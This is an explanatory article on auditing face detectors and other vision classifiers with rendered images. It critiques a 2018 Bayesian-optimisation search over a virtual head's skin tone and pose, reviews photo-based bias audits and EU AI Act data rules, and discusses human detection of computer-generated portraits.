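# Testing face detectors and other vision classifiers with computer-generated images

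## Why test a vision system with rendered images?

A computer vision system takes in an image and returns information about it, such as where the faces are, whose face it shows, or what kind of object is in the road. Developers and outside auditors mostly test these systems on photographs that people have labelled by hand, but they can also use rendered images. A graphics program computes a rendered image from an explicit 3D description of shapes, materials, lights and a camera, as in an animated film. A generated image instead comes from a model, such as a diffusion model, trained on photographs. The term "synthetic image" covers both.

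To test how skin tone affects a face detector, a tester can render a 3D model of one head in a room, facing the camera, and check that the detector finds the face. The tester then darkens the skin in small steps to the darkest tone on the scale, rendering the scene again each time and changing nothing else. If the detector stops finding the face at some step, skin tone must be the reason. A photographer cannot run this test, because getting darker skin means photographing another person, whose nose and haircut will also be different, and probably the light too. *Identifying Bias in AI using Simulation* (Daniel McDuff, Roger Cheng and Ashish Kapoor, 2018) used a rendered head to test four commercial detectors, but varied six of its properties together.

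### What the systems report and how they go wrong

*Robustness Disparities in Face Detection* (Dooley, Wei and colleagues, 2022) defines face detection as placing a rectangle around every face in an image. A detector can miss a face, report a face where there is none, or put the rectangle in the wrong place. Whether a misplaced rectangle counts as an error depends on how strict the tester is. The usual measure is intersection over union, which is the area shared by the reported box and the true box divided by the total area they cover. For example, if both boxes are 100 pixels square and one is 20 pixels to the side of the other, they share 8,000 pixels and together cover 12,000, which gives 0.67. The face counts as found if the tester requires 0.5, but the result counts as both a miss and a false alarm if the tester requires 0.75.

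A face recogniser starts from a face that a detector has already found. It turns and rescales the face to a standard position and condenses it into a list of numbers called a template, as Science News' *Can fake faces make AI training more ethical?* explains. The closer two templates are, the higher the recogniser scores them, and it declares a match when the score is above a threshold that somebody has chosen. It can wrongly match two different people, which is called a false match, or fail to match two pictures of the same person, a false non-match. Raising the threshold makes false matches rarer but false non-matches more common. A phone compares its user with one stored face, while a police search compares one face with a whole database, so even a low false match rate can match the face to strangers.

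An attribute classifier sorts a face into a category, such as "female" or "aged 30 to 40", and its error is the wrong category.

Missed faces deserve more attention than they usually get. They never reach the recogniser or the classifier, so no later stage can correct the error, and a user who sees no box may never learn that the detector missed a face.

### From a scene description to pixels

To render a face, the program needs the geometry of the head (usually a mesh of small polygons), the materials (how skin, hair and eyes reflect light), the position and strength of each light, and the camera's position, direction and lens. For every pixel, it calculates which surface point is visible to the camera, how much light reaches that point, and how much of that light the material reflects towards the camera. Faster methods count only light that comes straight from a lamp. Slower ones also follow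 light that has bounced off walls and other objects, which produces soft shadows and effects such as the red tint from a nearby curtain.

Veeravasarapu, Hota and colleagues (2015), in *Model Validation for Vision Systems via Graphics Simulation*, write the whole process as one function:

(X, O) = G(θ_W, θ_G)

Here θ_W stands for the settings of the virtual world, θ_G for the settings of the renderer, X for the images and O for their correct answers. O matters most to a tester. A tester who turns the head by 40 degrees already knows the angle, and the program can compute the true box around the face from the position of the mesh. Values that the tester sets before rendering, such as the angle, are called scene parameters, and nobody has to estimate them from the image afterwards. A combination that is rare in life, such as a heavily wrinkled face seen from below in dim light, takes no more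 work to produce than a common one.

### The limits of photographs

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) is the best-known photo audit of face analysis. Buolamwini and Gebru collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, and had a dermatologist decide each person's skin type on the six-step Fitzpatrick scale. In spring 2017 they sent the portraits to the gender classifiers sold by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. Error rates ranged from 20.8% to 34.7% for darker-skinned women and were at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. Those products are long out of date, and Science News reports that the gaps between groups in face recognition have since narrowed dramatically. The audit's design is still worth studying because, although it was careful, it ran into a problem that careful collection does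 not remove.

The problem with real photographs is that their attributes are often correlated. Of the African parliamentarians, 86% had darker skin, and of the European ones, 97% had lighter skin, so skin type nearly coincided with continent, and official photographers differed between the continents too. The European portraits tended to have higher resolution and less variation in pose. Default camera settings also often expose lighter skin better. Buolamwini and Gebru noticed this and repeated the analysis on the South African portraits alone, where pose and lighting were consistent and both skin groups were present. Darker-skinned women again had by far the highest error rates, 23.8% to 36.0%, compared with at most 5.7% for any other group.

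That is a good check, and it makes image quality an unlikely explanation for the whole gap. But it rests on few people, since lighter-skinned women made up 6.2% of the 437 South Africans, or about 27 individuals. It also cannot separate the effect of skin tone from the effects of other traits that vary with it. The two researchers acknowledge that darker skin alone may not be responsible, and that facial geometry or ways of presenting gender that were scarce in the training data could cause the errors.

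A dataset of photographs can have equal numbers of darker-skinned and lighter-skinned people, yet the two groups may still differ in lighting, position and pose. *Identifying Bias in AI using Simulation* gives this as a main argument for simulation. Some datasets also start from a skewed sample. Most large face collections were built by using a face detector to select images, so later tests that use them leave out the faces the detector missed. Labeled Faces in the Wild, for years the standard benchmark for face recognition, was by one estimate 77.5% male and 83.5% White.

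Dooley and colleagues used a method between testing with ordinary photographs and controlling the whole image. They took 66,662 photographs from four datasets and altered each one in 75 ways, using 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur, snow and sensor noise, at five strengths. They ran the resulting set of more than five million images through three commercial detectors (from Amazon, Microsoft and Google) and three academic ones. The output changed more for people who were older, darker-skinned, masculine in appearance or dimly lit. Because the testers controlled only the corruption and not who was in the photographs, they can attribute a change in output after blurring to the blur, but the test doesn't explain why blur does more harm to one group than to another. The researchers make no claim about the cause. The datasets also lacked true face boxes, so the researchers treated each detector's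 output on the clean photograph as the correct answer. If a detector missed a face in the clean photograph, that miss could not count as an error.

A more recent benchmark, Sony AI's FHIBE, shows what collectors of photographs can achieve with great effort. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) describes its 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas. The subjects consented, were paid, and reported their own ancestry, pronouns and age. The images come from 785 camera models, a variety of real optics that no renderer provides.

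Even so, crossing age group, pronoun, ancestry and skin tone gives 1,234 groups with a median of only nine images each. If a detector finds the face in all nine, its true miss rate for that group could still be as high as 28% (the 95% upper bound). That calculation assumes the images are independent, but most subjects contributed several. When Xiang and colleagues compared the best- and worst-served groups, they included only groups with at least ten subjects.

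FHIBE also offers the clearest recent example of bundled attributes. Models that detect whole persons were more accurate for darker skin on FHIBE, but for lighter skin on FACET, an earlier benchmark of web photographs. Using FHIBE's annotations, the team found that body pose, embraces between subjects, the shape of the image and the number of visible body points all correlated with the errors. For one detector, Faster R-CNN, the difference between skin tones was no longer statistically significant when they looked only at images with many visible body points. In the same way, they traced part of the face detector RetinaFace's lower accuracy on men to missing hair, which often meant baldness. Richly annotated photographs make this kind of analysis possible, but it can only correct for what somebody thought to annotate, and each correction leaves fewer images to count.

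Annotation is expensive, too. Xiang and colleagues bought 28,703 images for nearly $308,500 and spent about $450,000 more on quality checks, legal services and the data platform. That is roughly $74 per published image, not counting the salaries of the 25 researchers, engineers and managers who worked on the project. They discarded 5,855 images over faulty consent or copyright forms, and another 3,848 because the sender might not have been the person in the picture. Labels can also be unreliable. In *Fairness is in the details* (Lafargue, Claeys and Loubes, 2025), three non-experts sorted face images by Fitzpatrick type, and they agreed so rarely on types III and IV that the researchers merged the two.

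### Sensitive data and the AI Act

Photographs of identifiable people are personal data. FHIBE's subjects can withdraw at any time, and the team has promised to replace any data they remove. Most older collections were assembled without asking the subjects for permission. In response to the findings of 2018, IBM built its Diversity in Faces dataset from a million Flickr pictures without their owners' permission, and faced a large backlash.

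European law adds a reason to try synthetic data first. Bias tests often need data that reveal ethnic origin or health, or biometric data used to identify someone. Such data belong to the "special categories" that EU data protection rules restrict most tightly. Article 10(5) of the AI Act of 2024 therefore made an exception that let providers of high-risk systems process special categories to detect and correct bias, but only if other data, including synthetic data, would not suffice.

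The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, deleted Article 10(5) of the AI Act and moved its rule to a new Article 4a. Sensitive data are still permissible only if the task "cannot be effectively fulfilled by processing other data, including synthetic or anonymised data". Organisations that deploy high-risk systems may now also rely on the exception, as may providers and deployers of other AI systems and models, where a bias is likely to endanger health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. All of them must record why other data would not have sufficed. The amendments also postponed the main duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. The act's definition of biometric data, reproduced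 in Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the law, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), gives facial images as an example.

A company that wants to label its customers' photographs by ethnic origin needs to explain why a synthetic test was not good enough. The law sets no standard for "effectively". Whether a synthetic test is good enough is an empirical question, and the answer depends on what the company wants to find out.

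### Three kinds of claim

The weakest claim a tester may want to make is that a failure exists, and one rendered image is enough to show it. If people see a face in the image and the detector finds none, the detector has failed on that image. This doesn't show that the detector would also miss a real person in the same pose and light, but a tester can check that by taking a photograph.

Rendered images have a great advantage in testing whether a particular property, and no other, causes an error. The tester can change only that property on a single virtual head, while someone auditing photos can only compare existing images. The weakness is that changing a scene parameter may not reproduce all the effects of the real property it represents. For example, darkening a virtual head's skin in front of an idealised camera leaves out a real camera's automatic exposure, which may be part of how darker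 skin leads to errors in practice.

Then there is the claim that a failure happens this often in use. It needs two ingredients, as the formula for the overall miss rate shows:

miss rate = Σ P(miss | condition) × P(condition)

Suppose a detector misses 2% of faces in good light and 20% in dim light. A test set with equal numbers of both gives a miss rate of 11%, but at an entrance where one face in ten is dimly lit, the rate is 3.8%. Testers can use rendered images to estimate the miss rate in each kind of light, if the rendered faces are close enough to real ones, but somebody has to measure how common each kind of light is where the system is used. The gap between the test set's miss rate and the rate in use grows if the tester hunts for failures, choosing each new image based on earlier results, because the share of failures then depends on the search as much as on the detector.

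Researchers encountered the same distinction long before deep learning. In the early 1990s, Robert Haralick and others proposed treating a vision algorithm as a statistical estimator and measuring, partly by simulation, how its output deviates as the input gets worse. *Simulations for Validation of Vision Systems* (Veeravasarapu, Hota and colleagues, 2015) applied this idea with modern graphics, at a time when published findings on synthetic images conflicted. In a 2008 study, training motion and depth estimators on crudely shaded scenes had hurt their performance on real footage. In a 2011 study, tests in a photorealistic virtual city had produced the same ranking of several image features as real data. Veeravasarapu and colleagues explained that errors in the virtual scene pass through the renderer and the vision system into the conclusion, and that a ranking can remain correct despite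 errors that would make estimates of amounts wrong.

One test compared rendered and real footage on an assumption common in video surveillance, that when the light changes, the pixels in a small patch keep their order from darkest to brightest. A correlation of 1 means that the order is fully preserved, and 0 means that it is lost. Averaged over whole scenes, the two kinds of footage agreed well. The correlations were 0.67 for rendered and 0.65 for real footage by day, 0.46 and 0.54 in fog, and 0.24 and 0.26 at night. Agreement was much poorer for particular kinds of patch. At the edges of shadows, the correlation was 0.09 in rendered scenes, the worst of six patch types, but 0.60 in real footage, the third best. A designer who relied on the rendered figure would have abandoned the assumption at shadow edges, where it held moderately well in real video.

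## How were commercial face detectors tested with a rendered head?

In 2018, McDuff, Cheng and Kapoor tested four commercial face detectors using only renderings of a single head. Unlike Veeravasarapu and colleagues, they had no real footage to compare with their renderings, and they looked to a published photo study for confirmation.

### One head, one room, six parameters

*Identifying Bias in AI using Simulation* describes the set-up. The three researchers worked in AirSim, a simulator for autonomous vehicles that Microsoft built on the Unreal game engine. They placed a virtual head and torso in a room with windows, overhead lights and spotlights, and varied six scene parameters continuously:

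| Scene parameter | From | To |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Skin type | lightest (Fitzpatrick I) | darkest (Fitzpatrick VI) |
| Skin age | no wrinkles | heavy wrinkles |
| Pitch (nodding) | −85° | 85° |
| Yaw (turning left or right) | −145° | 145° |
| Mouth | closed | open |
| Eyes | open | closed |

For the mouth and eyes, the researchers used the 0-to-5 intensity scale of the Facial Action Coding System, a standard way of grading facial movements. They didn't vary the lights or camera, although the simulator allowed it, and they kept the shape of the head the same throughout.

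McDuff, Cheng and Kapoor sent each image to the face detection services of Microsoft, Google, IBM and Face++. As far as they knew, all four used deep neural networks trained on millions of images, but the companies had not published detailed descriptions of the training data. According to the services' documentation, Microsoft's could detect faces as small as 36 by 36 pixels and Face++'s as small as 48 by 48. The researchers argued that a rendered face looks like a photograph at such low resolutions.

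Each image scored 0 if the service found the head and 1 if it didn't. Machine learning researchers call this a 0-1 loss. The paper gives no rule for how well the reported rectangle had to fit, so a badly placed one presumably counted as finding the head.

### How the search picks the next face

A tester could try every combination of settings, but ten settings for each of six parameters already make a million images. Random sampling can work with far fewer, but earlier results don't affect which images it tries next. After the detector misses a hundred heads in profile, the next image is no more likely to show a profile.

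The researchers compared random sampling with Bayesian optimisation, which does use earlier results. Brochu, Cora and de Freitas (2010), in *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions*, present it as a method for finding the maximum of a function that is expensive to evaluate. Here the function takes the six scene parameters and returns the loss, and evaluating it once means rendering one face and sending it to one service. The search repeats four steps:

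1. Record the loss for every face rendered so far.
2. Fit a statistical model, a Gaussian process, to these results. For any combination of settings, rendered or not, it gives a predicted loss μ and a standard deviation σ. Predictions close to a known result stay close to that result and have a small σ. Far from any result, σ is large.
3. Use μ and σ to score the faces that the search could render next.
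4. Render the face with the highest score, send it to the service, and return to step 1.

The score in step 3 was expected improvement, which is the average amount by which the next result should exceed the best one so far. "Best" here means the highest loss, since the tester wants failures. *Constrained Bayesian Optimization with Noisy Experiments* (2017) gives the formula for finding a minimum. Rewritten for a maximum, it is:

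EI(θ) = (μ(θ) − f\*) Φ(z) + σ(θ) φ(z), where z = (μ(θ) − f\*) / σ(θ)

θ stands for the scene parameters and f\* for the highest loss so far. Φ and φ are the cumulative distribution and the density of the standard normal distribution. A face can get a high score because the model expects a miss (high μ) or because the model knows little about that part of the parameter space (high σ). Brochu and colleagues call the first exploitation and the second exploration.

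A small invented example shows how the two interact. Suppose yaw is the only parameter, running from 0° (facing the camera) to 145°, and the tester has rendered two heads. The detector found the one at 0° and missed the one at 100°, so f\* is 1. Before it had any results, the model expected a loss of 0.5 at every angle, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Each result affects predictions mainly within about 30° (the "length scale" of the model). At six other angles, the model then gives:

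| Yaw | Predicted loss μ | Standard deviation σ | Expected improvement | Expected improvement after a miss at 125° |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25° | 0.17 | 0.35 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 50° | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.034 | 0.027 |
| 75° | 0.83 | 0.35 | 0.073 | 0.038 |
| 110° | 0.97 | 0.16 | 0.053 | 0.046 |
| 125° | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.080 | – |
| 145° | 0.66 | 0.47 | 0.066 | 0.035 |

At 125°, for instance, z is (0.855 − 1) / 0.354 = −0.41, and the expected improvement is −0.145 × 0.341 + 0.354 × 0.367 = 0.080. This is the highest score of the six, so the search renders the head at 125° next. A miss is more likely at 110°, but the model's uncertainty there is so low that the expected improvement is small. The score at 25° is close to zero because the detector found the head at a nearby angle.

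Suppose the detector also misses the head at 125°. The highest score is now at 110°, between two known misses. The model predicts an impossible loss of 1.04 there because it draws a smooth curve through the results without limiting the loss to 1. The search moves on only if the detector misses the head at 110° too, and 75° then scores slightly higher than 145°. By then, three of the search's four images show heads turned more than 90° from the camera.

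The smoothness comes from the kernel, the formula that sets how strongly results at two points are related. McDuff, Cheng and Kapoor used the standard kernel, the radial basis function, and cited Snoek, Larochelle and Adams (2012), *Practical Bayesian Optimization of Machine Learning Algorithms*, for their settings. But Snoek and colleagues call the curves from this kernel "unrealistically smooth" for practical problems and recommend a rougher one, the Matérn 5/2. A detector's results change abruptly when it flips from "found" to "missed" at some angle. Using the smoother kernel probably slowed the search, but it cannot turn a detected face into a miss.

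Expected improvement is also a poor match for the researchers' goal of finding a diverse set of failures. It is designed to find a single maximum, which the search reaches the first time the detector misses the face, and it doesn't reward a new kind of failure over another of the same kind. *Characterizing Bias in Classifiers using Generative Models* (McDuff, Ma and colleagues, 2019), a follow-up with generated faces, added a reward for distance from the failures already found.

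### How much faster was the search?

After 800 images, Bayesian optimisation had found 724 failures, 44% more than the 503 found by random sampling. For IBM's service, which had the fewest misses, the researchers reported a gain of over 500%.

*Identifying Bias in AI using Simulation* gives no total for the two counts, which is needed to calculate the share of failures. If the counts are averages per service, the detectors missed 63% of the random heads and 91% of the heads that the search chose. If they are sums over all four services, the total is 3,200 and the shares are 16% and 23%. Averages seem more likely, because the researchers plotted the combined curves with a standard error band, which fits an average over services better than a sum. The range of yaw angles also suggests averages. If random sampling spread the angles evenly, 38% of the heads were turned more than 90° away from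 the camera, and a pooled miss rate of 16% would mean that the services reported a face on more than half of those.

The IBM figure is hard to reconcile with this. Even if IBM's service missed all 800 heads that the search chose, a sixfold gain means it missed at most 133 of 800 random heads, although about 300 of those should have been facing away. We can't tell why from the published numbers. IBM's detector may have often accepted the side or back of a head as a face, the random angles may have clustered near the front, or the researchers may have measured the gain earlier in the run.

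If the counts are averages, the size of the gain depends largely on how often a service already misses random heads, because no search can do better than a miss on every image. When a service misses 63% of random heads, a search can find at most 59% more failures, so 44% more is a good result. At a 10% miss rate, it could find up to ten times as many failures as random sampling does. McDuff, Cheng and Kapoor took IBM's large gain as a sign that the search helps more as failures become harder to find, but this is partly simple arithmetic. If failures were very rare, the search would also have to find a first one before it had anything but zeros to learn from.

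They also predicted a "much more dramatic" gain with more parameters, because the cost of random sampling or a grid grows exponentially with their number. That is true of a grid. With random sampling, the average number of images per failure is one divided by the share of the space in which the detector fails, however many parameters there are. If one image in fifty is a failure, it takes fifty images on average to find one, whether the tester varies six parameters or sixty. Bayesian optimisation has trouble of its own with many parameters. Frazier (2018), in *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization*, considers it best suited to fewer than 20, and the researchers' own list of what one might vary, with three axes of head rotation and 28 facial movements, already exceeds that before any lights. (Later work on rendered faces has also used another kind of search, based on policy gradients.)

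Frazier describes the method as one for functions that take minutes or hours to evaluate. A query to a face detection service is much faster, and it costs little. In *Robustness Disparities in Commercial Face Detection*, an earlier version of the test with corrupted photographs, Dooley, Goldstein and Dickerson (2021) sent just over five million images to three commercial services for $17,507.55. That is about a tenth of a cent per query, so another 800 images would cost about a dollar. Rendering takes additional time, but a game engine can draw many frames per second. For a test with six parameters, a tester who wanted more failures could simply have taken a larger random sample.

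### When no detection is the right answer

At a yaw of 145°, the image shows the back of the head, an ear and perhaps the edge of a cheek. At a pitch of 85°, it shows the top of the head or the underside of the chin. Most people would say that such an image shows a head without a face, but the test still counted a miss if the service detected no face.

We can roughly estimate how many of the 503 failures were of this sort by supposing that a head has no detectable face when it is turned by more than 90° or tilted by more than 60°. If the angles are evenly spread, this applies to 56% of random images, or about 450 of the 800. If the services correctly reported no face in all of these, they missed only 53 of the 350 heads with a visible face, a miss rate of 15% rather than 63%. The true figure could well be higher or lower, since the limits are arbitrary and IBM's result suggests that at least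 one service did find some of the heads this rule excludes. But the reported counts can't be used as miss rates for visible faces.

The search makes this worse because it looks for settings where a miss is likely, and showing the back of the head is one of the most reliable ways to get one. In the one-parameter example, the search immediately chose that view. A service that missed 91% of the heads the search sent it may therefore have been right to report no face in most of them.

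This would have been easy to prevent. A program can compute from the 3D scene how much of the face is visible to the camera and leave out images below some limit. Testers can also show a sample of the failures to people and keep only those in which people see a face.

### Why failures found by search are not error rates

The main finding was that, for all four services, the missed faces tended to have darker skin than the detected ones and, to a lesser extent, more wrinkles. The difference was smallest for IBM. The researchers thought this was probably because IBM had improved its detector after *Gender Shades*, but they didn't test this explanation.

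According to the caption of their figure, the differences were apparent after 1,000 images with Bayesian optimisation but not with random sampling. The researchers present this as a strength of Bayesian optimisation, which they say reveals the bias with fewer images. But the search could also have produced part of the difference.

A search returns to places where it has already found failures, so the make-up of its failures depends on where it spent its images. Suppose half of all possible heads face away from the camera, and the detector misses every one of them, whatever the skin tone. Of the heads that face the camera, it misses 4% of the dark-skinned and 2% of the light-skinned ones. The true miss rates are then 52% for dark skin and 51% for light skin. Now suppose the first few misses happen to be on dark-skinned heads facing away, and the search spends most of its 800 images near them:

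| Heads | Images | Misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dark skin, facing away | 600 | 600 |
| Dark skin, facing the camera | 50 | 2 |
| Light skin, facing away | 100 | 100 |
| Light skin, facing the camera | 50 | 1 |

Dark-skinned heads make up 602 of the 703 misses, or 86%, although the true miss rates for dark and light skin are almost the same. Dividing the misses by the number of images in each skin tone still gives different rates, 93% for dark skin and 67% for light skin, because the search also chose different head angles for the two.

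This example is extreme, and a small real difference that draws the search towards darker skin, and that the search then magnifies, seems more likely to me than pure chance to explain the actual result. If each search were equally likely to drift towards lighter or darker skin, all four would end up on the darker side one time in 16. It would happen more often if the four searches started from the same images, but the paper doesn't say whether they did.

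The direction of the skew therefore probably reflects how these detectors actually respond to this head, but the failures don't show how large the skew really is.

The random sample is the better guide to the size of any skin-tone effect, but it could still hide a sizable one. Suppose the services missed 63% of 1,000 random heads, and the miss rate rose steadily by 15 percentage points from the lightest skin to the darkest. On the researchers' scale from 0 (lightest) to 1 (darkest), the missed heads would then be only about 0.05 darker on average than the detected ones. A significance test would usually detect that difference, which is nearly three standard errors, but the researchers compared boxplots, where it is easy to overlook.

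The heads that face away also shrink any measured effect of skin tone, which can hardly matter when no face is visible. Under the rough rule above, 44% of random heads show a face, so a gap of 15 points over all heads would mean a gap of about 34 points over the heads that show one. A detector could therefore be badly biased on visible faces without the bias being obvious in the random sample. Randomly sampling a narrower range of angles would have been a much more sensitive test and would have measured miss rates directly.

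This problem also arises in active learning, where a program chooses which examples people should label for training. *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (2021) explains that examples chosen this way no longer follow the population distribution, so plain averages over them are biased. One remedy is to weight each example by the inverse of its probability of selection. *On the reusability of samples in active learning* (2022) reports that this makes the estimated error rate unbiased but increases its variance.

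In an even sample, each of the table's four rows would have 200 images. The table has 600 images of dark-skinned heads facing away, so each counts as a third of an image. Light-skinned heads facing away count double, and all heads facing the camera count four times. For dark skin, the weighted misses come to 600/3 + 2 × 4 = 208 out of 400 weighted images, which gives the true rate of 52%. The same calculation for light skin gives 204/400, or 51%. The extra variance shows in the difference between the skin tones, which comes entirely from three misses among the heads facing the camera.

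McDuff, Cheng and Kapoor could not have weighted their results by the inverse of each face's selection probability. Their search always renders the face with the highest score, so at each step that face has a probability of 1 and all others have 0, which has no inverse. A tester who wants to find failures and also estimate miss rates can choose the face at random for, say, every fifth image and compute the rates from those images alone.

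### Does agreement with photographs settle it?

The researchers answer doubts about their finding by saying that the biases "are consistent with previous results on photo datasets", citing Buolamwini and Gebru's *Gender Shades*. Both studies tested services from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, and both found more errors on darker skin. But *Gender Shades* tested gender classifiers, and a service can detect a face and still get the gender wrong. The audit also compared skin types and genders but not ages, so it doesn't support the finding about wrinkles.

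The test with corrupted photographs is a closer comparison, because it measured face detection itself and included two of the services from the rendered test, Microsoft's and Google's. In the one dataset with skin types, Dooley and colleagues found that corruption changed the number of reported faces in 9.7% of cases for darker skin and 8.5% for lighter skin. Every service had higher error rates for older people in every dataset. In one dataset, the odds of an error were 31% higher for the oldest group than for the youngest. In *Are Commercial Face Detection Models as Biased as Academic Models?* (2022), Dooley, Wei and Goldstein found that academic detectors also handled noise less well in pictures of older people.

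The photograph results are decent support for the direction of both findings, but weak evidence of their size. They came after the rendered test, so the researchers could not have tuned their test to match them. The misses in the rendered test were "heavily skewed", while the gap in the photographs was 1.2 percentage points and appeared only when blur, noise or snow was added. On the clean photographs, Dooley and colleagues put the error rate at well under 1%. Age also means different things in the two tests. An older person in a photograph may have grey hair, glasses and a differently shaped face, while the virtual head only got more wrinkles.

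The photographs also show that the gap in errors between skin tones depends on the light, which is a problem because McDuff, Cheng and Kapoor measured it in a single room, under one arrangement of lamps and windows. In bright surroundings, the odds of an error were 9% higher for darker skin than for lighter skin. In dim surroundings they were only 3% higher, although dim light made errors more common overall. The background may also affect the gap, since a face stands out less against a wall of a similar shade.

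Using a single head limits the result even more. Every image shows the same nose, jaw and hairline, so the test can't measure how much the effect of skin tone varies from person to person, however many images the researchers rendered. A detector might miss this head at the darkest settings but have no trouble with another. Adding heads was expensive. A year later, McDuff and colleagues gave the time and cost of building varied 3D faces as a reason for turning to generated ones.

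## Can people tell rendered faces from photographs at low resolution?

A detector's failure to find a virtual head counts against it only if the head looks enough like a real one. In *Identifying Bias in AI using Simulation*, McDuff, Cheng and Kapoor defend the realism of their virtual head by noting that many detectors accept 36-by-36-pixel faces. They write of their renderings that "at low resolutions we would argue that they are indistinguishable from photographs".

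They did not test this on anyone, although the test is simple: show people small images of both kinds and ask which is which. Researchers at Dartmouth College had done something close to it a few years earlier for a different reason, because American juries sometimes have to decide whether an illegal image shows a real child or a computer-generated one. (Whether a detector could react to differences that people miss is a separate problem, which the next section takes up.)

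### What shrinking removes

To shrink an image, a program replaces each block of pixels with its average. Shrinking from 600 to 36 pixels a side combines about 278 pixels into one. If a face 15 cm wide fills the frame, each pixel goes from covering a quarter of a millimetre of skin to covering about 4 mm. Pores and single hairs are much smaller than 4 mm, so they disappear into the average. So does most sensor noise, the random speckle that a camera adds. If the noise in each pixel is independent, averaging 278 pixels divides it by √278, or about 17. Noise of five brightness levels out of 256 becomes 0.3 of a level, which is lost in rounding.

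A low-resolution image still shows where the eyes, mouth and hairline are, which side of the face is lit, and the overall colour of the skin. An iris is about three pixels wide. This is enough for people to recognise familiar faces in very low-resolution images, the first result in a list of face perception results published by UC San Diego.

The low-resolution argument therefore works if renderings differ from photographs only in fine detail. If the shading around the eyes is also slightly wrong, or the skin colour is a little too even, some of the difference will remain at 36 pixels.

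### An experiment with six image sizes

In *Assessing and Improving the Identification of Computer-Generated Portraits* (2016), Holmes, Banks and Farid used 30 portraits that artists had rendered between 2013 and 2015 and posted on computer graphics websites. They matched each portrait with a photograph of a person of similar age, gender, race, pose and accessories. They gave all 60 images the same average brightness, colour and contrast so that nobody could use these simple differences to tell the two kinds apart.

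The observers were 250 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Each saw all 60 portraits once, ten at each of six sizes, from 100 to 600 pixels along the longest side. They had to wait three seconds before answering whether the portrait was computer-generated or photographic, and whether it showed a man or a woman. The gender question was meant to catch people who clicked at random, and the researchers excluded one person for this reason.

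According to *Real or virtual*, Dartmouth's 2016 press release, observers classified 92% of the photographs correctly but only 60% of the renderings. These scores don't separately measure how well people recognise photographs and renderings, because both also depend on how often observers answer "photograph". Somebody who always gave that answer would score 100% on photographs and 0% on renderings without being able to tell them apart.

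Signal detection theory separates the ability to tell two classes apart from a preference for one answer. It assumes that each image gives the observer an impression of how artificial it looks, and that these impressions follow one bell curve for renderings and another, equally wide, for photographs. The observer answers "rendered" whenever the impression is above some cut-off. The sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. Moving the cut-off changes the percentages of renderings and photographs that the observer calls "rendered", but it doesn't change d′.

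To calculate it, let H be the share of renderings that observers call rendered, and F the share of photographs that they wrongly call rendered. With z as the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution and φ as the normal density:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

β = φ(z(H)) / φ(z(F))

The second quantity, β, measures the bias. It is 1 if the observer has no preference and above 1 if the observer favours answering "photograph". Here H is 0.60 and F is 1 − 0.92 = 0.08, so d′ = 0.25 − (−1.41) = 1.66 and β = 0.386 / 0.149 = 2.6. Holmes and colleagues report an average d′ of 1.64 and an average β of 2.46 over the six sizes. An observer with the same sensitivity and no bias would get about 79% of each kind of image right.

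A second group of 250 people did the same task after looking at ten other renderings and ten other photographs, all with the correct answer shown. The results for both groups were:

| Longest side in pixels | d′ without training | d′ with training | β without training | β with training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 1.45 | 1.42 | 2.61 | 1.45 |
| 200 | 1.57 | 1.68 | 2.34 | 1.32 |
| 300 | 1.73 | 1.69 | 2.21 | 1.15 |
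| 400 | 1.67 | 1.82 | 2.40 | 1.18 |
| 500 | 1.73 | 1.88 | 2.62 | 1.11 |
| 600 | 1.68 | 1.91 | 2.60 | 1.33 |

Among untrained participants, reducing the portraits from 600 to 100 pixels lowered d′ by only 0.23. For an unbiased observer, accuracy would fall from 80% to 77%, even though the smaller image has one thirty-sixth as many pixels.

Training mainly changed observers' bias. Afterwards, they correctly identified 76% of the renderings and 85% of the photographs, while the average d′ rose only from 1.64 to 1.73. (The paper's text gives the average β after training as 1.51, but the values in its table average 1.26.) At 100 pixels, training did not raise d′. The training examples were all 600 pixels in size, so people may have learned to look for details that the smallest portraits lacked. Shrinking the images reduced sensitivity about twice as much in trained observers as in untrained ones,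 which gives some support to McDuff, Cheng and Kapoor.

### Why 52% is not chance

*How Realistic is Photorealistic?* (Holmes, 2015), the undergraduate thesis behind the paper, reports that observers in this experiment correctly identified only 52.31% of the renderings at 100 pixels, which it describes as near chance. This result seems to give the low-resolution argument much stronger support.

However, observers called about 52% of renderings "rendered" but only about 8% of photographs. Given equal numbers of both, an image called rendered was therefore more than six times as likely to be a rendering as a photograph. If people could not tell the two apart, the two rates would be equal and d′ would be 0, far below the measured 1.45. The low score on renderings comes from the bias towards answering "photograph".

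A motivated viewer would probably do better than these observers, who received 50 cents however well they did. In a follow-up experiment, *Identifying Computer-Generated Portraits* (Mader, Banks and Farid, 2017) found that the right incentives improved performance significantly. Matching the portraits' brightness and colour also removed clues that a less careful comparison would have left in.

Some renderings were much more convincing than others. Averaged over all sizes, only 23.3% of observers recognised the most convincing one as computer-generated. We therefore can't tell from an average d′ whether a particular virtual head would pass for a photograph, and nobody showed the head from the 2018 detector study to observers. But Holmes had picked the most photorealistic portraits available, on which artists may have spent days. A head in a game engine that has to draw many frames per second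 would probably not have been more convincing.

### Which clues survive?

Two more experiments in the thesis help explain why size mattered so little. In one, 250 people saw the same portraits at 600 pixels with a single feature at full contrast and the rest of the face faded to 2.5%. d′ was 0.94 for the eyes, 0.87 for the mouth and 0.51 for a cheek, where missing pores would presumably be most obvious. All three are well below the result for whole faces, so people apparently combine clues from several parts of the face, and skin texture alone is a weak clue.

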